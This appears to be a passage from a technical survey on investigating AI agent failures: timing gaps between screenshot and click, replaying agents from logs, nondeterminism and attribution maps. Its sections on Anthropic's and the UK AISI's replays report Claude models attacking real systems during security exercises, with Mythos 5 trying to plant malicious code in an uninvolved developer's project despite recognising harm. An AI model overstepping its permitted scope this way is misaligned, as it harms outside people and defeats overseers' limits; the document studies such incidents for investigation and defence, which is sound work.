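An investigator with only a log of pixels has to work out what each thing on the screen was. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes an open-source tool that instead gives desktop agents a list of possible targets and records the list. An entry can contain an object's role, name, state, position and available actions, and the source of the information. The entry for the subscription box might read "checkbox, 'Faster checkout', ticked, from the accessibility data". Accessibility data are the descriptions that software provides for screen readers and similar aids. Where they are missing, TACTILE uses text recognised in the screenshot, or the image itself.

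The tool stores a full list of interface elements and sends the model a shortened one. An investigator can compare the two to narrow down an error. If the element the agent needed is missing from the full list, the tool never found it. If it is only in the full list, the tool filtered it out before the model could choose it. If it is in both, the investigator can check which element the agent selected, how the tool carried out the action, and whether anything confirmed the result. In one recorded task, scheduling a meeting in Zoom, the interface grew to 468 elements when the date picker was open. A screenshot of that window wouldn't show which of those elements the model had received as options.

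Object records also capture things that a screenshot doesn't show. One disturbance in Wu and colleagues' benchmark is a transparent frame that covers a web page and intercepts clicks. In the screenshot, the page looks normal and the agent seems to have clicked the right button. A record of the page structure could reveal the frame.

But the descriptions can be wrong or out of date, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A shop's website might draw its own tick box and fail to update the accessibility data when someone ticks it. The object record would list the box as empty while the screenshot shows a tick. If the agent received only the list, its mistake was reasonable given its input, and the investigator needs the screenshot to discover that the list was wrong. Video timelines and drawing areas often have no useful descriptions, so the image may be the only evidence of what they showed.

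## When the scene changes between observation and action

Even a log that contains the exact image the model received may not explain a wrong result, because the screen may have changed before the agent acted. Suppose the user tells the agent to buy the printer cartridge only if the total is under £30.

| Time | On the page | In the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Total: £28 | The controlling program takes a screenshot |
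| 1.9 s | The shop updates the total to £34 | The model is still processing the screenshot |
| 3.1 s | Total: £34 | The model outputs "total £28, under the limit" and a click on "Place order" |
| 3.4 s | Total: £34 | The program clicks |
| 4.5 s | "Thank you for your order" | The program takes the next screenshot |

The log shows a correct reading of the price, then an order that broke the user's condition. An investigator who compared the first screenshot with the £34 invoice might blame a hidden delivery charge. Buttons can also move between the screenshot and the click. For example, a banner may load above a form and push "Place order" down, so that the click lands on the banner.

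Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* gap. The term comes from operating systems, where a program may check a file's permissions and then open the file by name a moment later. If someone points that name to another file in between, the program opens a file it never checked.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, apply the idea to web pages. The agent observes the page in state $s_c$ (check) and acts on it in state $s_u$ (use). Its action $a$ goes wrong if

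$$s_c \neq s_u \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u)$$

Here $\mathrm{Bind}(a, s)$ is the element or value that the action refers to in state $s$. The second condition excludes harmless changes, such as a ticking clock. In the purchase, the button stays in place, but the price that the click accepts rises from £28 to £34. The formula fits less well when a one-time login code expires, because the agent types the same code into the same field but the site no longer accepts it. Jiang and colleagues count such cases too.

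*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) divides the gap between observation and action further by recording when the screen changes, when a new image becomes available, when the program commits to an action, and when the application receives it. A decision is "stale" if the agent used an old image although a newer one was available before the commitment. A change after the commitment "invalidates" an action that was correct until then. Agents can also miss information that disappears before they observe it, or act too late. The total delay is not enough to diagnose a failure. Two of the paper's runs had the same delay of 400 milliseconds between observation and click, but one failed because of a change before the commitment and the other because of a change after it.

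### Measuring the gap

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the time between the program capturing a screenshot and sending the click or keystroke to the operating system. On ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, this gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. It varies greatly with the task and the model. Claude averaged 4.06 seconds on a simple checkout page, while one step with Qwen3.6-plus took 35.2 seconds. The ten tasks ran on one virtual machine, so their average can't be taken as typical of all agents, but Chen and Wang also report 5.3 seconds for a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, on a task as simple as clicking a notification.

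Xu then had another program on the same computer change the screen one second after the screenshot. In one test, a window appeared over the "Place Order" button. Claude clicked on that window in all 45 trials and consistently reported that it had clicked "Place Order". GPT-4o clicked on the window in 57.8% of trials and Qwen3.6-plus in none. These two models hit the window less often because they aimed slightly lower on the screen, often or always below the window's edge, not because they noticed it.

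Jiang and colleagues tested more agents but did not time each one. They ran ten open-source agents on five real websites and nine web pages they built to change on a fixed schedule. Some pages moved or covered a button, some changed a price or stock level, and others let a code expire. They estimated 10 to 15 seconds between observation and action for the agent they later used to test a defence.

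Seven of the ten agents failed in all 14 cases. Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use handled the five cases in which the layout changed, because they select a button by its identity in the page's code instead of by coordinates. If the button moves, the agent still clicks it, and if the button disappears, the click usually fails instead of landing on something else. But these agents failed the other nine cases, because selecting the right button doesn't help when the price beside it has changed.

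Tests on some of the real websites were very strict. An agent failed if it reported a share price that the page had since updated. The page updated every few seconds, so a person reading the price aloud would often fail too.

### Checking again just before the click

One remedy is to check the screen again immediately before acting. In Jiang and colleagues' version, a monitor starts when the agent observes the page. It records added or removed elements and changes to text, certain attributes and the size of visible elements. Just before the action, the program checks whether the monitor has recorded anything. If it has, the program cancels the action and alerts the user.

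Jiang and colleagues ran each of the 14 cases ten times with an agent from OpenAI's sample code. Without the check, every case went wrong at least once, and adding a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions made no difference. No case went wrong with the check, which adds less than 0.05 seconds per step and leaves about 0.13 seconds before the click.

An attacker could still aim for that remaining window. If the time until the check is equally likely to fall anywhere between $a$ and $b$ seconds, a single change at the best possible moment lands in a window of length $w$ with probability

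$$p_{\max} = \frac{w}{b-a} = \frac{0.13}{15-10} = 2.6\%$$

Such changes succeeded only twice in one set of 1,000 trials and three times in another, presumably because real planning times vary more than the formula allows for.

The study reports no false-alarm rate. The page changed in all 14 cases, so a check that cancelled every action would have scored just as well. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless adverts can set off the monitor. If a page swaps adverts every five seconds and the model takes ten to respond, the program might never click.

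Xu's desktop check takes a fresh screenshot and compares it with the one the model received. It also compares the lists of open windows.

| What it compares | When it cancels the action | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click | Structural similarity falls below 0.92, where 1 means identical | Changes elsewhere on the screen |
| The rest of the screen | More than 0.2% of pixels change noticeably in brightness | Small changes |
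| The list of open windows | A new window has a word such as "warning" in its title | Hidden windows that were already on the list, and new ones with ordinary titles |

With Claude, this check stopped all 180 attacks that visibly changed the screen, and it added less than 0.1 seconds. It stopped almost none of the attacks that changed the page's code without changing its appearance. A monitor inside the browser could catch some of those, but it can't detect another program's window.

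Xu's check would probably also let the £34 purchase through. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 0.2% of the screen is about 4,100 pixels. If "28" becomes "34" in digits 10 pixels wide and 16 tall, at most 320 pixels change. Even if the digits are right beside the button, the changed pixels make up only about 1% of the inner square, so the similarity would probably stay above 0.92.

Lower thresholds would detect the price change but raise more false alarms. Xu found no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. Even a 2% rate per action would interrupt about 64% of 50-step tasks at least once. The trials also used a desktop with little background activity. A video of 320 by 180 pixels covers 2.8% of the screen and could trigger the check at every step.

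Comparing the page's structure avoids some of these alarms. *WebFovea* (2026) describes a web agent that takes a fingerprint of the page before and after each action. The fingerprint consists of the address, title, number of elements, length of the text, scroll position and input focus. Ticking clocks and rotating carousels don't affect it. But "£28" and "£34" are equally long, so this fingerprint would miss the new price. It missed a tooltip for the same reason, and for some actions the agent now also compares a hash of the text. The agent uses the comparison to find out what an action did. To detect a timing gap, a program would need one fingerprint from the time of the screenshot and another from just before the click.

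OpenAI's sample code uses a much narrower check. Just before clicking, it confirms that the coordinates are still inside the permitted control. This detects a button that has moved and is not triggered by adverts elsewhere, but it does not cover prices. For the cartridge, the most useful check would be to read the total again and compare it with the £30 limit.

After a failed check, restarting the model from a new screenshot can make things worse if the screen keeps changing. Chen and Wang had a model click a balloon that drifted at 2 pixels a second. The original click hit it in all 100 trials, but when the program restarted the model, the extra delay made every click miss. At 4 pixels a second the original clicks missed too, but all 100 hit when the program kept the model's choice of target and took only the coordinates from a newer image. Restarting worked well (98 to 99 successes) when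 a balloon or code changed once and then stayed the same.

Such updates take about a millisecond, but Chen and Wang wrote them separately for each task. They also don't help if the right action itself changes, for instance from buying to selling. And they complicate the record, because the final click depends on both the image from which the model chose its target and a later image that supplied the coordinates.

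### When the click hits a different element

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, place timing gaps within a wider group of errors. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority but misuses it because it is mistaken about what it is acting on. In the visual version, the model intends to click one element, $e_{\text{perceived}}$, but its coordinates belong to another on the real screen:

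$$e_{\text{perceived}} \neq e_{\text{actual}}$$

An agent can click something other than the button it intended because the screen changed, because its grounding was poor, or because malicious software altered the screenshot before the model received it. If the log contains only the altered screenshot, the agent appears to have clicked the intended button. An image taken directly from the display would show the discrepancy. The definition does not cover the cartridge's price, because the agent clicked the button it intended to.

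Liu and colleagues propose a separate program that checks each click, so that the agent's misreading doesn't also distort the check. The program compares the part of the screenshot around the click with stored pictures of permitted and restricted controls, and the agent's written reasoning with descriptions of safe and dangerous actions. On 260 screenshots of professional software, each with one correct and three wrong simulated clicks, the best version blocked 87.4% of the wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of the correct ones. It took about 14 milliseconds per click on a powerful graphics processor.

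In ordinary use, wrong clicks are much rarer than in this test. If 50 of 1,000 clicks were wrong, the program would block about 44 of them along with 106 correct ones, so roughly seven in ten alarms would be false. The program also needs a fresh screenshot to catch a change between the agent's screenshot and its click, because the old screenshot still shows the intended button in the area around the click.

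As evidence that wrong clicks are common, *Visual Confused Deputy* cites a 2025 benchmark in which 56.7% of actions missed their target. It also cites an accuracy of 43.6% for the best specialist model on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding controls in professional software. These figures are out of date. *GroundAnything* (2026) reports 93.17% for GPT-6 Astra on ScreenSpot-Pro, so about 7% of clicks still miss. Whole tasks are harder. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of tasks on a desktop benchmark in August 2026. The failures include bad plans as well as wrong clicks.

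A click on the wrong element can still have the right effect. In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran three smaller open models on a code-hosting site and an online shop, where 80% to 91% of clicks landed inside the marked target. When they carried out the clicks that had missed, about one in five on the code site and one in three in the shop did what the target would have done, for example because a product's picture and its title open the same page. An investigator therefore needs to know both which element was clicked and what it did.

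When models missed more than half of their clicks, a grounding error was the natural first explanation for a wrong click. With a current model, investigators have more reason to check whether the screen changed before the click, especially since tests on still screenshots, such as ScreenSpot-Pro, can't reveal timing errors.

### Old images in cars and robots

Physical scenes can also change before a car or robot acts, and its sensors may take readings at different moments. Suppose a cyclist is crossing the road at 5 metres per second, and a car's lidar measures her position 50 milliseconds before the camera photographs her. She moves 25 centimetres in between. Software that combines the readings without correcting for the delay could misplace her or list her twice. If the recorder stamps both readings with the time the software combined them, the record won't show that they were taken at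 different moments.

Slow processing can also make a robot act on an old view of the scene. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) describes a robot that updates its understanding of the scene three to five times a second but plans its movements at every control step, using its current joint positions. At four updates a second, each update takes a quarter of a second to finish and stays in use for another quarter of a second, so a single movement can combine the arm's current position with a view of the table that is between a quarter and half a second old.

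*Same Path, Less Time* (2026) reports measured computing times of 150 milliseconds for π0.5 and 206 milliseconds for SmolVLA, both current vision-language-action models (VLAs). With one control step every 50 milliseconds, three steps pass while π0.5 computes. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) defines the full delay as the time from camera capture, through the network and the computation, to the command, so it is longer than the computing time alone.

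A robot can stand still while it waits for the model, but objects around it may move. *FlashVLA* (2026) points out that if the robot keeps moving, it carries out the new plan from a position that the model never received. The plan's first movements are then already out of date when the plan arrives.

An example in *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) shows how old an image can be when a robot acts on it. The model plans 12 movements at a time, and the robot carries out eight of them. The second plan starts from an image taken at step 5, and the computation takes four steps. By then the plan's first four movements are obsolete, so the robot skips them and carries out the remaining eight, for steps 9 to 16. The movement at step 16 relies on an image that is 11 steps old. At 50 milliseconds a step, that is 0.55 seconds, long enough for a person walking at 1.4 metres per second to cover 77 centimetres. An investigator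 who paired this movement with the camera frame from step 16 might see a hand in the gripper's way and conclude that the model had failed to recognise it, although the image from step 5 contained no hand.

In some designs, a single movement depends on several images. *RAVEL* (2026) refines upcoming movements over several control steps as new images arrive, so the record has to list every image that contributed to each movement.

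### The times a record needs

Besides the images and actions themselves, a step record needs these times, from one clock or from clocks with known offsets:

| Time | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Capture of each image or sensor reading | How old the input was when the agent acted |
| Start of each model run, with the images it used | Whether a newer image was available |
| Changes on the page or in the scene | Whether they came before or after the decision |
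| Commitment to the action | When new information could no longer affect it |
| Last check before the action, with its result | How much time remained for an undetected change |
| Sending and receipt of each command | Whether the delay arose in the computation or in delivery |

When several clicks or movements follow one image, each needs its own timestamps. A decision can also come before the event that triggers the action. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) tests an agent whose main model prepares responses in advance so that the agent can act within 600 milliseconds. When something happens on the screen, a small program picks the prepared response that matches.

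Changes to the scene are the hardest thing to record, because screenshots from before and after may both miss them. In *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) built 149 desktop tasks in which the screen changes between an agent's actions. In one, a "Cache Error" message appears briefly and the agent should click "Refresh". Agents that relied on single screenshots missed the message and kept clicking "Login". The repeated clicks would look baffling in a log of those screenshots, but a screen recording would show the message.

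In the cartridge purchase, a log of page changes would show that the price changed at 1.9 seconds, before the model's output at 3.1 seconds. Checking the total again before the click would have prevented the order. If the price had changed at 3.39 seconds, 10 milliseconds before the click, even a check like Jiang and colleagues' would probably have run too early to catch it.

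## Re-running the agent on recorded inputs

Once an investigator knows which inputs an agent received and when, they can replay them in three ways, which support different conclusions.

The narrowest form of re-run uses only the perception software on the logged sensor data. If Molly's car kept its camera frames and the detector again lists a litter bin at her position, the misclassification is a repeatable response to those frames. If it lists a pedestrian instead, something must have differed between the original run and the re-run. The saved frames may be more or less compressed than the originals, or the software may have been tracking her since before the recording began. The detector's output does not affect the next frame, so the logged frames remain valid inputs throughout the re-run, but the re-run does not show what the planner would have done.

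To reconstruct what a car perceived, investigators have to re-run the car's own detector. In *Automated vehicle data pipeline for accident reconstruction*, Beck, Arvin and colleagues (2023) turned raw lidar, radar and camera data into pictures for investigators who don't know the car's perception system. They demonstrated this with YOLO, a general-purpose object detector, on public driving recordings, and took their two crash cases from a simulator. If YOLO finds a pedestrian in the frames, she was recognisable, which helps in judging the car's detector, but the car may not have recognised her.

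The investigator can also run the whole agent while keeping the log fixed. The agent receives each logged input and returns an action, but nothing carries the action out. The comparison is sound up to the first action that differs from the original. After that, the logged inputs still reflect the original action. Suppose the replayed agent starts braking at 8 metres per second squared where the original kept its speed. The car should then be 4 metres behind its logged position after one second and 16 metres behind after two, but the frames still come from a car that never slowed down. Uber's re-run of the Tempe data on newer software can therefore support a claim about when the new version would first have braked, but the investigator would have to calculate separately where the car would have stopped.

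With a computer-using agent, the recorded inputs stop matching the agent's actions more abruptly. If the re-run agent opens the subscription terms instead of clicking "Place order", the next logged screenshot still shows a confirmation of the order. An investigator can avoid this mismatch by restoring the logged history before each step, asking the agent for one action, and discarding that action before the next step. This tests every decision against the real history but doesn't show where a different decision would have led.

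Finding that out requires running the agent in a simulation rebuilt from the log, where its actions change what it receives next. Once the agent departs from the log, the software has to generate camera views, human reactions or shop pages that were not part of the original event. Each of these can influence the agent's next action, so errors build up and the simulation drifts from the original event.

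### Rebuilding a drive from its log

A car that drives past a parked van records only the sides of the van that face its cameras. If the simulated car takes another path, or the van pulls out, the simulation needs the other sides too. *RECAST* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates them. It rebuilds the scene with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as small, soft-edged coloured blobs that software can render from new viewpoints. From one view of a vehicle in a real driving log, the system produces a complete 3D model and places it in the scene. The researchers then ran an image-based planner in the scene and controlled how it and the other vehicle interacted.

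To make the generated vehicles more realistic, Zhao and colleagues adapted an existing generator with 600,000 images of about 20,000 real vehicles. This reduced a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images by 18%. But the measure reflects how closely generated vehicles resemble real ones in general, so it can't show whether the far side of this particular van had a ladder on it. If the agent's response depends on the far side, the replay tests its response to generated details that may be wrong. An investigator should therefore have more confidence in results from paths close to the logged one.

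### What exact replay needs

An agent may act differently even when it receives the same input again. An exact replay requires the same model version, settings and random starting values ("seeds"), as well as the full context, including hidden instructions and any earlier reasoning the model received. The hardware also has to do the arithmetic in the same way.

Random choice is the most obvious obstacle. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually draws one at random. The developer can make it always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, but small differences in arithmetic can still change which token that is. Computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. In BF16, a compact number format that many models use, the numbers between 256 and 512 come in steps of 2. Rounding after each addition gives

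$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258$$

On a provider's servers, the order can depend on how many other users' requests the chip is processing in the same batch. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example in which a tiny numerical difference changes the model's next word from "eggs" to "butter". In a computer-using agent, such a difference could turn a click into a scroll, and the rest of the run would follow from the scroll.

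*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. According to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy on a set of mathematics problems varied by up to 9%, and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. Reasoning models' answers diverged on essentially every problem within about the first 100 tokens.

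Using more precise 32-bit numbers removed nearly all the variation in accuracy. Engineers have also written routines that give the same result for any batch size, though they reportedly reduce the speed of the main calculations by about 20%. Newer routines aim to give identical results on different chip designs. These methods make future runs repeatable, but they can't recover the original action if nobody recorded the conditions under which the chip computed it.

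Hosted models pose a further problem because the provider can withdraw or change them. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) mentions a method that compares outputs to detect whether a provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise version. An investigator could use such a check if someone had saved reference outputs before the incident.

A newer model is a poor substitute for the model that originally acted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic ran several models from the point just before a harmful step that Claude Mythos 5 had taken in one incident. On the next turn, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of runs and the newer Claude Opus 5 held back in all of them. Someone who could test only Opus 5 might have concluded that the original event was nearly impossible.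 Yet from a decision point in another incident, Opus 5 almost never held back.

Outsiders would struggle to repeat these tests. Two of the four incidents involved an internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, but found in its own tests that the security filters for several of its recent models would stop a replay within the first 7,000 tokens.

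### How much results vary between runs

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an agent based on GPT-5, given ten attempts at each task in a desktop benchmark, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% on all ten attempts. It therefore both succeeded and failed on roughly four tasks in ten.

An agent can have the same pass rate in two runs but different outcomes on individual tasks. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini attempted the same 278 tasks twice from screenshots and passed 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks, about 48, had a different outcome the second time.

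More recent models vary less. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra made five attempts at each of 50 desktop tasks. In one set-up, it earned full credit on every attempt at 40 tasks, on no attempt at five, and on only some attempts at the other five.

An agent with consistent outcomes may still take different steps from run to run, though. If it has an independent 98% chance of repeating each logged action, it will repeat all 50 actions of a task in $0.98^{50}$, or 36%, of runs. Investigators also tend to study moments when the agent did something unusual, and its behaviour there may vary more than on ordinary tasks. A single replay is therefore weak evidence that the log is wrong if the result differs, or that the action was typical if it matches.

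It is better to run the replay many times and report a rate. Suppose an investigator restores the cartridge purchase to the step before the order, with the subscription box ticked, and runs it 40 times. The agent clicks "Place order" straight away in 34 runs, unticks the box first in four, and asks the user in two. The report should give 34 of 40, or 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of 71% to 93%. It should also state the model version, the settings, the starting step, what counted as the same action, and who or what classified the results.

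This shows that the original click was typical of the agent in that situation. If only 2 of the 40 runs had matched, the click could still have happened as logged, because an agent that handles a million purchases will make many choices that have a 5% chance.

### Removing one thing

The 85% rate doesn't tell the investigator whether the agent noticed the tick. For that, they need a counterfactual replay. The effect of the changed element on action $a$ is

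$$\Delta = P(a \mid x) - P(a \mid x')$$

where $x$ is the logged input and $x'$ is the same input with one element changed. The table adds two such changes to the made-up example.

| What the agent receives | Clicks "Place order" straight away | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The logged input | 34 of 40 | 85% | 71% to 93% |
| The same, with the tick erased | 35 of 40 | 87.5% | 74% to 95% |
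| The same, with the full-size screenshot | 6 of 40 | 15% | 7% to 29% |

Erasing the tick makes almost no difference, so there's no sign that the agent used it, although 40 runs can't rule out a small effect. With the full-size screenshot, the rate falls by 70 percentage points. The agent usually acts on the tick when the tick is clearly visible, which strongly suggests that the shrunken image caused the mistake.

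The changed element can also be a word in the instruction or a sensor reading. Researchers use such removals to test the explanations that driving models generate for their actions, and attribution methods repeat them across a whole image to score its parts. The edit has to be consistent across all the agent's inputs. Painting Molly out of the camera frames achieves little if she still appears in the lidar data, and a distance reading of zero could mean an object touching the car rather than no object. If a computer-using agent also receives the interface structure as text, that text must list the box as empty too, and any earlier note by the agent that mentions the tick must be removed.

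In a modular car, the investigator can edit the object list instead. In *Assessing Effects of Object Detection Performance on Simulated Crash Outcomes*, Galloway (2023) measured on a test track how far a car's detections of another vehicle were from the vehicle's true position, then simulated collisions with both the true and the detected positions. The errors changed the predicted injury risk by an amount that depended on the crash type and the evasive manoeuvre. An investigator could put a pedestrian's true position into the list to test whether the planner could have avoided her with perfect perception.

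Edited images can mislead if they look unlike anything in the model's training data. Painting out a pedestrian may leave behind a smear on the road, her shadow, or a patch that flickers from frame to frame. If the car then behaves differently, the cause might be one of these traces rather than her absence. As a control, the investigator can paint out an equally large patch of empty road. If that changes the action as much as removing the pedestrian did, the investigator has measured the effect of the painting. Filling the gap in several ways also helps, because an effect that appears with only one kind of filling probably comes from the filling.

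Screens are easier to edit, because the investigator can often reload the page with the box unticked and capture an ordinary screenshot. Rebuilt driving scenes can also be edited. *Real2Sim* (2026) represents each object as a separate cluster of blobs, so an editor can move it by specifying a new position. Its examples include moving a black car into the next lane, turning a white car by 15 degrees, and placing a copy of the white car two car lengths ahead. The paper argues that editing objects already in the scene gives more realistic results than importing models from a library. But the rendered images can differ from camera images, so the investigator should first check that the agent behaves the same in the unedited reconstruction as on the original frames.

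### Anthropic's replays of its own incidents

Two investigations from 2026 applied these methods to agents that used computers mainly through commands and text replies. The text was their delivered input, as screenshots are for other computer-using agents. Both investigations concerned capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network.

In the incidents Anthropic assessed in September, the instructions stated that the Claude models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they attacked real systems. Much of the text the models received indicated that those systems were real, so Anthropic wanted to know whether they had recognised this and whether that had affected their actions.

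Anthropic first ran something close to a perception-only replay. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each reply from the incident in isolation and asked whether the reply came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the replies to be probably real. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled the evidence as real for only 1% of actions. It had treated the replies as part of the simulation for 72% and ignored the question for 27%. The comparison is slightly unfair because nobody had asked the model this question during the incident, which could explain why it ignored the question for 27% of actions but not why it treated the replies as simulated for 72%.

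Anthropic then edited the transcript shortly before the point where Mythos 5 committed to a harmful plan, and let the model continue for five turns. Adding evidence that the system was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs. The model evidently noticed the evidence, but this made no clear difference to its actions. Adding a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan in every run, although in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

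The replays showed that Claude Opus 4.7 had made a different mistake, about permission. It had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. In unedited replays, it acted against the company in about 69% of runs. Adding a registration record for a long-established business, which made the company look more real, left the rate at about 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero.

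The internal research model had stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic restarted it from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the original outcome may have been lucky. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions in about 43% of runs. Anthropic could not tell whether the chances were independent, and if they were not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

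### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

In July 2026, during a security exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into the software project of a real developer who had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs.

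Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work. They first neutralised wording in the summary such as "persona" for the developer. They then added between 0 and 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person outside the exercise. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, with up to 50 turns per replay, using a simulator with no internet access to generate the replies to the model's commands. Separately, they asked the model about the developer and the limits of the exercise.

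With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays (12%, 95% interval 4% to 30%). Preparing for the attack counted as continuing, as did attempting it.

The attacks continued after the researchers neutralised the misleading wording, so the wording can't fully explain them. The summary still described the model's earlier work towards the attack, which may have led the model to continue. The gap between answers and actions also depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of seven models often attacked despite answering yes. When they asked only whether the developer was real, the gap was clear in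 just three.

One blunt line stopped the original plan in Anthropic's replays, while 16 additions failed in AISI's. The position of the text may partly explain the difference. In another of Anthropic's tests, a reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 at once in 90% of replays when it was the last thing in the input, but in 40% when three more turns followed it. AISI's additions were in a summary at the start, and the model could then work for up to 50 turns. An investigator therefore needs to know the order of an agent's inputs as well as their content.

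Edited text can look artificial to a model, just as edited images can. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it too often suspected that it was in a simulation. In a related test with 100 invented scenarios, 89% of its runs contained a statement in the reasoning that the replies to its commands were fabricated, compared with below 10% for Mythos 5.

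The results of fully simulated re-enactments also depend heavily on their design. In Anthropic's version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In AISI's 100 scenarios, the same models tried to deliver malicious code in 60%, 1% and 0.3% of runs. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, such as faking an identity, and its simulator tried to provoke misbehaviour. Mythos 5 misbehaved far more often than the two newer models in both tests, so the comparison between models is more reliable than any individual rate.

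## Tracing an action to parts of the image

Painting Molly out of the camera frames tests whether the car reacted to her. An investigator who doesn't yet know what the car reacted to can instead score every part of the image and display the scores as a heat map. The scores can come from attention, gradients or masking, and these methods sometimes highlight different parts of the same image.

### How the scores work

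Most current vision-language-action models (VLAs) and computer-using agents are transformers. A transformer cuts an image into small squares called patches and turns each patch into a token, which at this stage is a list of numbers. The words of the instruction and the action being computed have tokens too. In each layer, every token collects information from other tokens. Token $i$ has a query $q_i$, and every token $j$ has a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The better the query matches a key, the more of that token's value the network passes on:

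$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{token } i \text{ receives } \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights $A_{ij}$ are the *attention*, and for each token they add up to 1. To draw an attention map, a researcher takes the weights from the action tokens to the image patches, averages them over the attention calculations that run in parallel in a layer, and overlays the result on the image.

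An attention map depends on which layer and which tokens the researcher picks. Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, use the instruction's tokens, so their map shows which image patches the words attend to, rather than which patches the movement tokens attend to. They also trained a robot model's attention to match where a separate program predicted a person would look. Success on one set of simulated tasks rose from 85.9% to 95.5%. The maps look more human after this training, but the model was trained to produce that resemblance, so it is weak evidence of what determines the robot's movements.

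**Gradient scores** measure how much the output would change if part of the input changed slightly. If $f$ is the strength of the braking command and $x_j$ is a patch, the simplest score is the size of $\partial f/\partial x_j$. One backward calculation through the network gives the scores for all patches, but they only describe the effect of tiny changes. If the command is already at its maximum, making Molly slightly fainter may not change it, so her gradient may be zero even though removing her would release the brakes.

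Gradients can also estimate the effect of larger changes inside a network. In *activation patching*, researchers copy internal activations from one run into another and see whether the action changes. *Attribution patching* uses gradients to estimate the results without making every swap. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two methods on robot models. The estimates closely matched the results of real swaps in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5, especially in its early layers, so a gradient method that works on one model still needs to be checked on others.

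**Masking** one patch at a time is slow, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, hide many patches at random, run the model, and repeat this with other random selections. With $N$ masks, the score of patch $j$ is

$$S_j = \frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N} (1-m_{kj})\,\lVert \hat a_k - a^* \rVert^2$$

where $a^*$ is the original action, $\hat a_k$ is the action under mask $k$, $m_{kj}$ is 1 if the mask leaves the patch visible and 0 if it hides it, and $p$ is the probability that a patch stays visible. A patch scores highly if the action tends to change a lot when that patch is hidden. The method replaces hidden patches with a blurred version of the image.

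With 100 masks, this took 5.18 seconds for a single moment in a robot's task, compared with 0.079 seconds for one ordinary run of the model. That is too slow to run while a robot works, but fast enough for an investigation. Testing every patch separately in three camera views of 256 patches each would take 768 runs. The score is harder to interpret when several actions are equally good. If a robot could pass a box on either side, a large change in the action may only mean that the robot switched sides.

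### A braking command from four regions

Suppose a car computes its braking command, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a single attention calculation over four image regions. Each region has an attention weight and a value, which is the amount of braking it indicates. The command is the sum of each region's weight times its value. Masking a region sets its value to zero and, to keep the example simple, leaves the weights unchanged.

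| Region | Attention | Value | Drop in the command when masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked van | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Molly | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| Road surface | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
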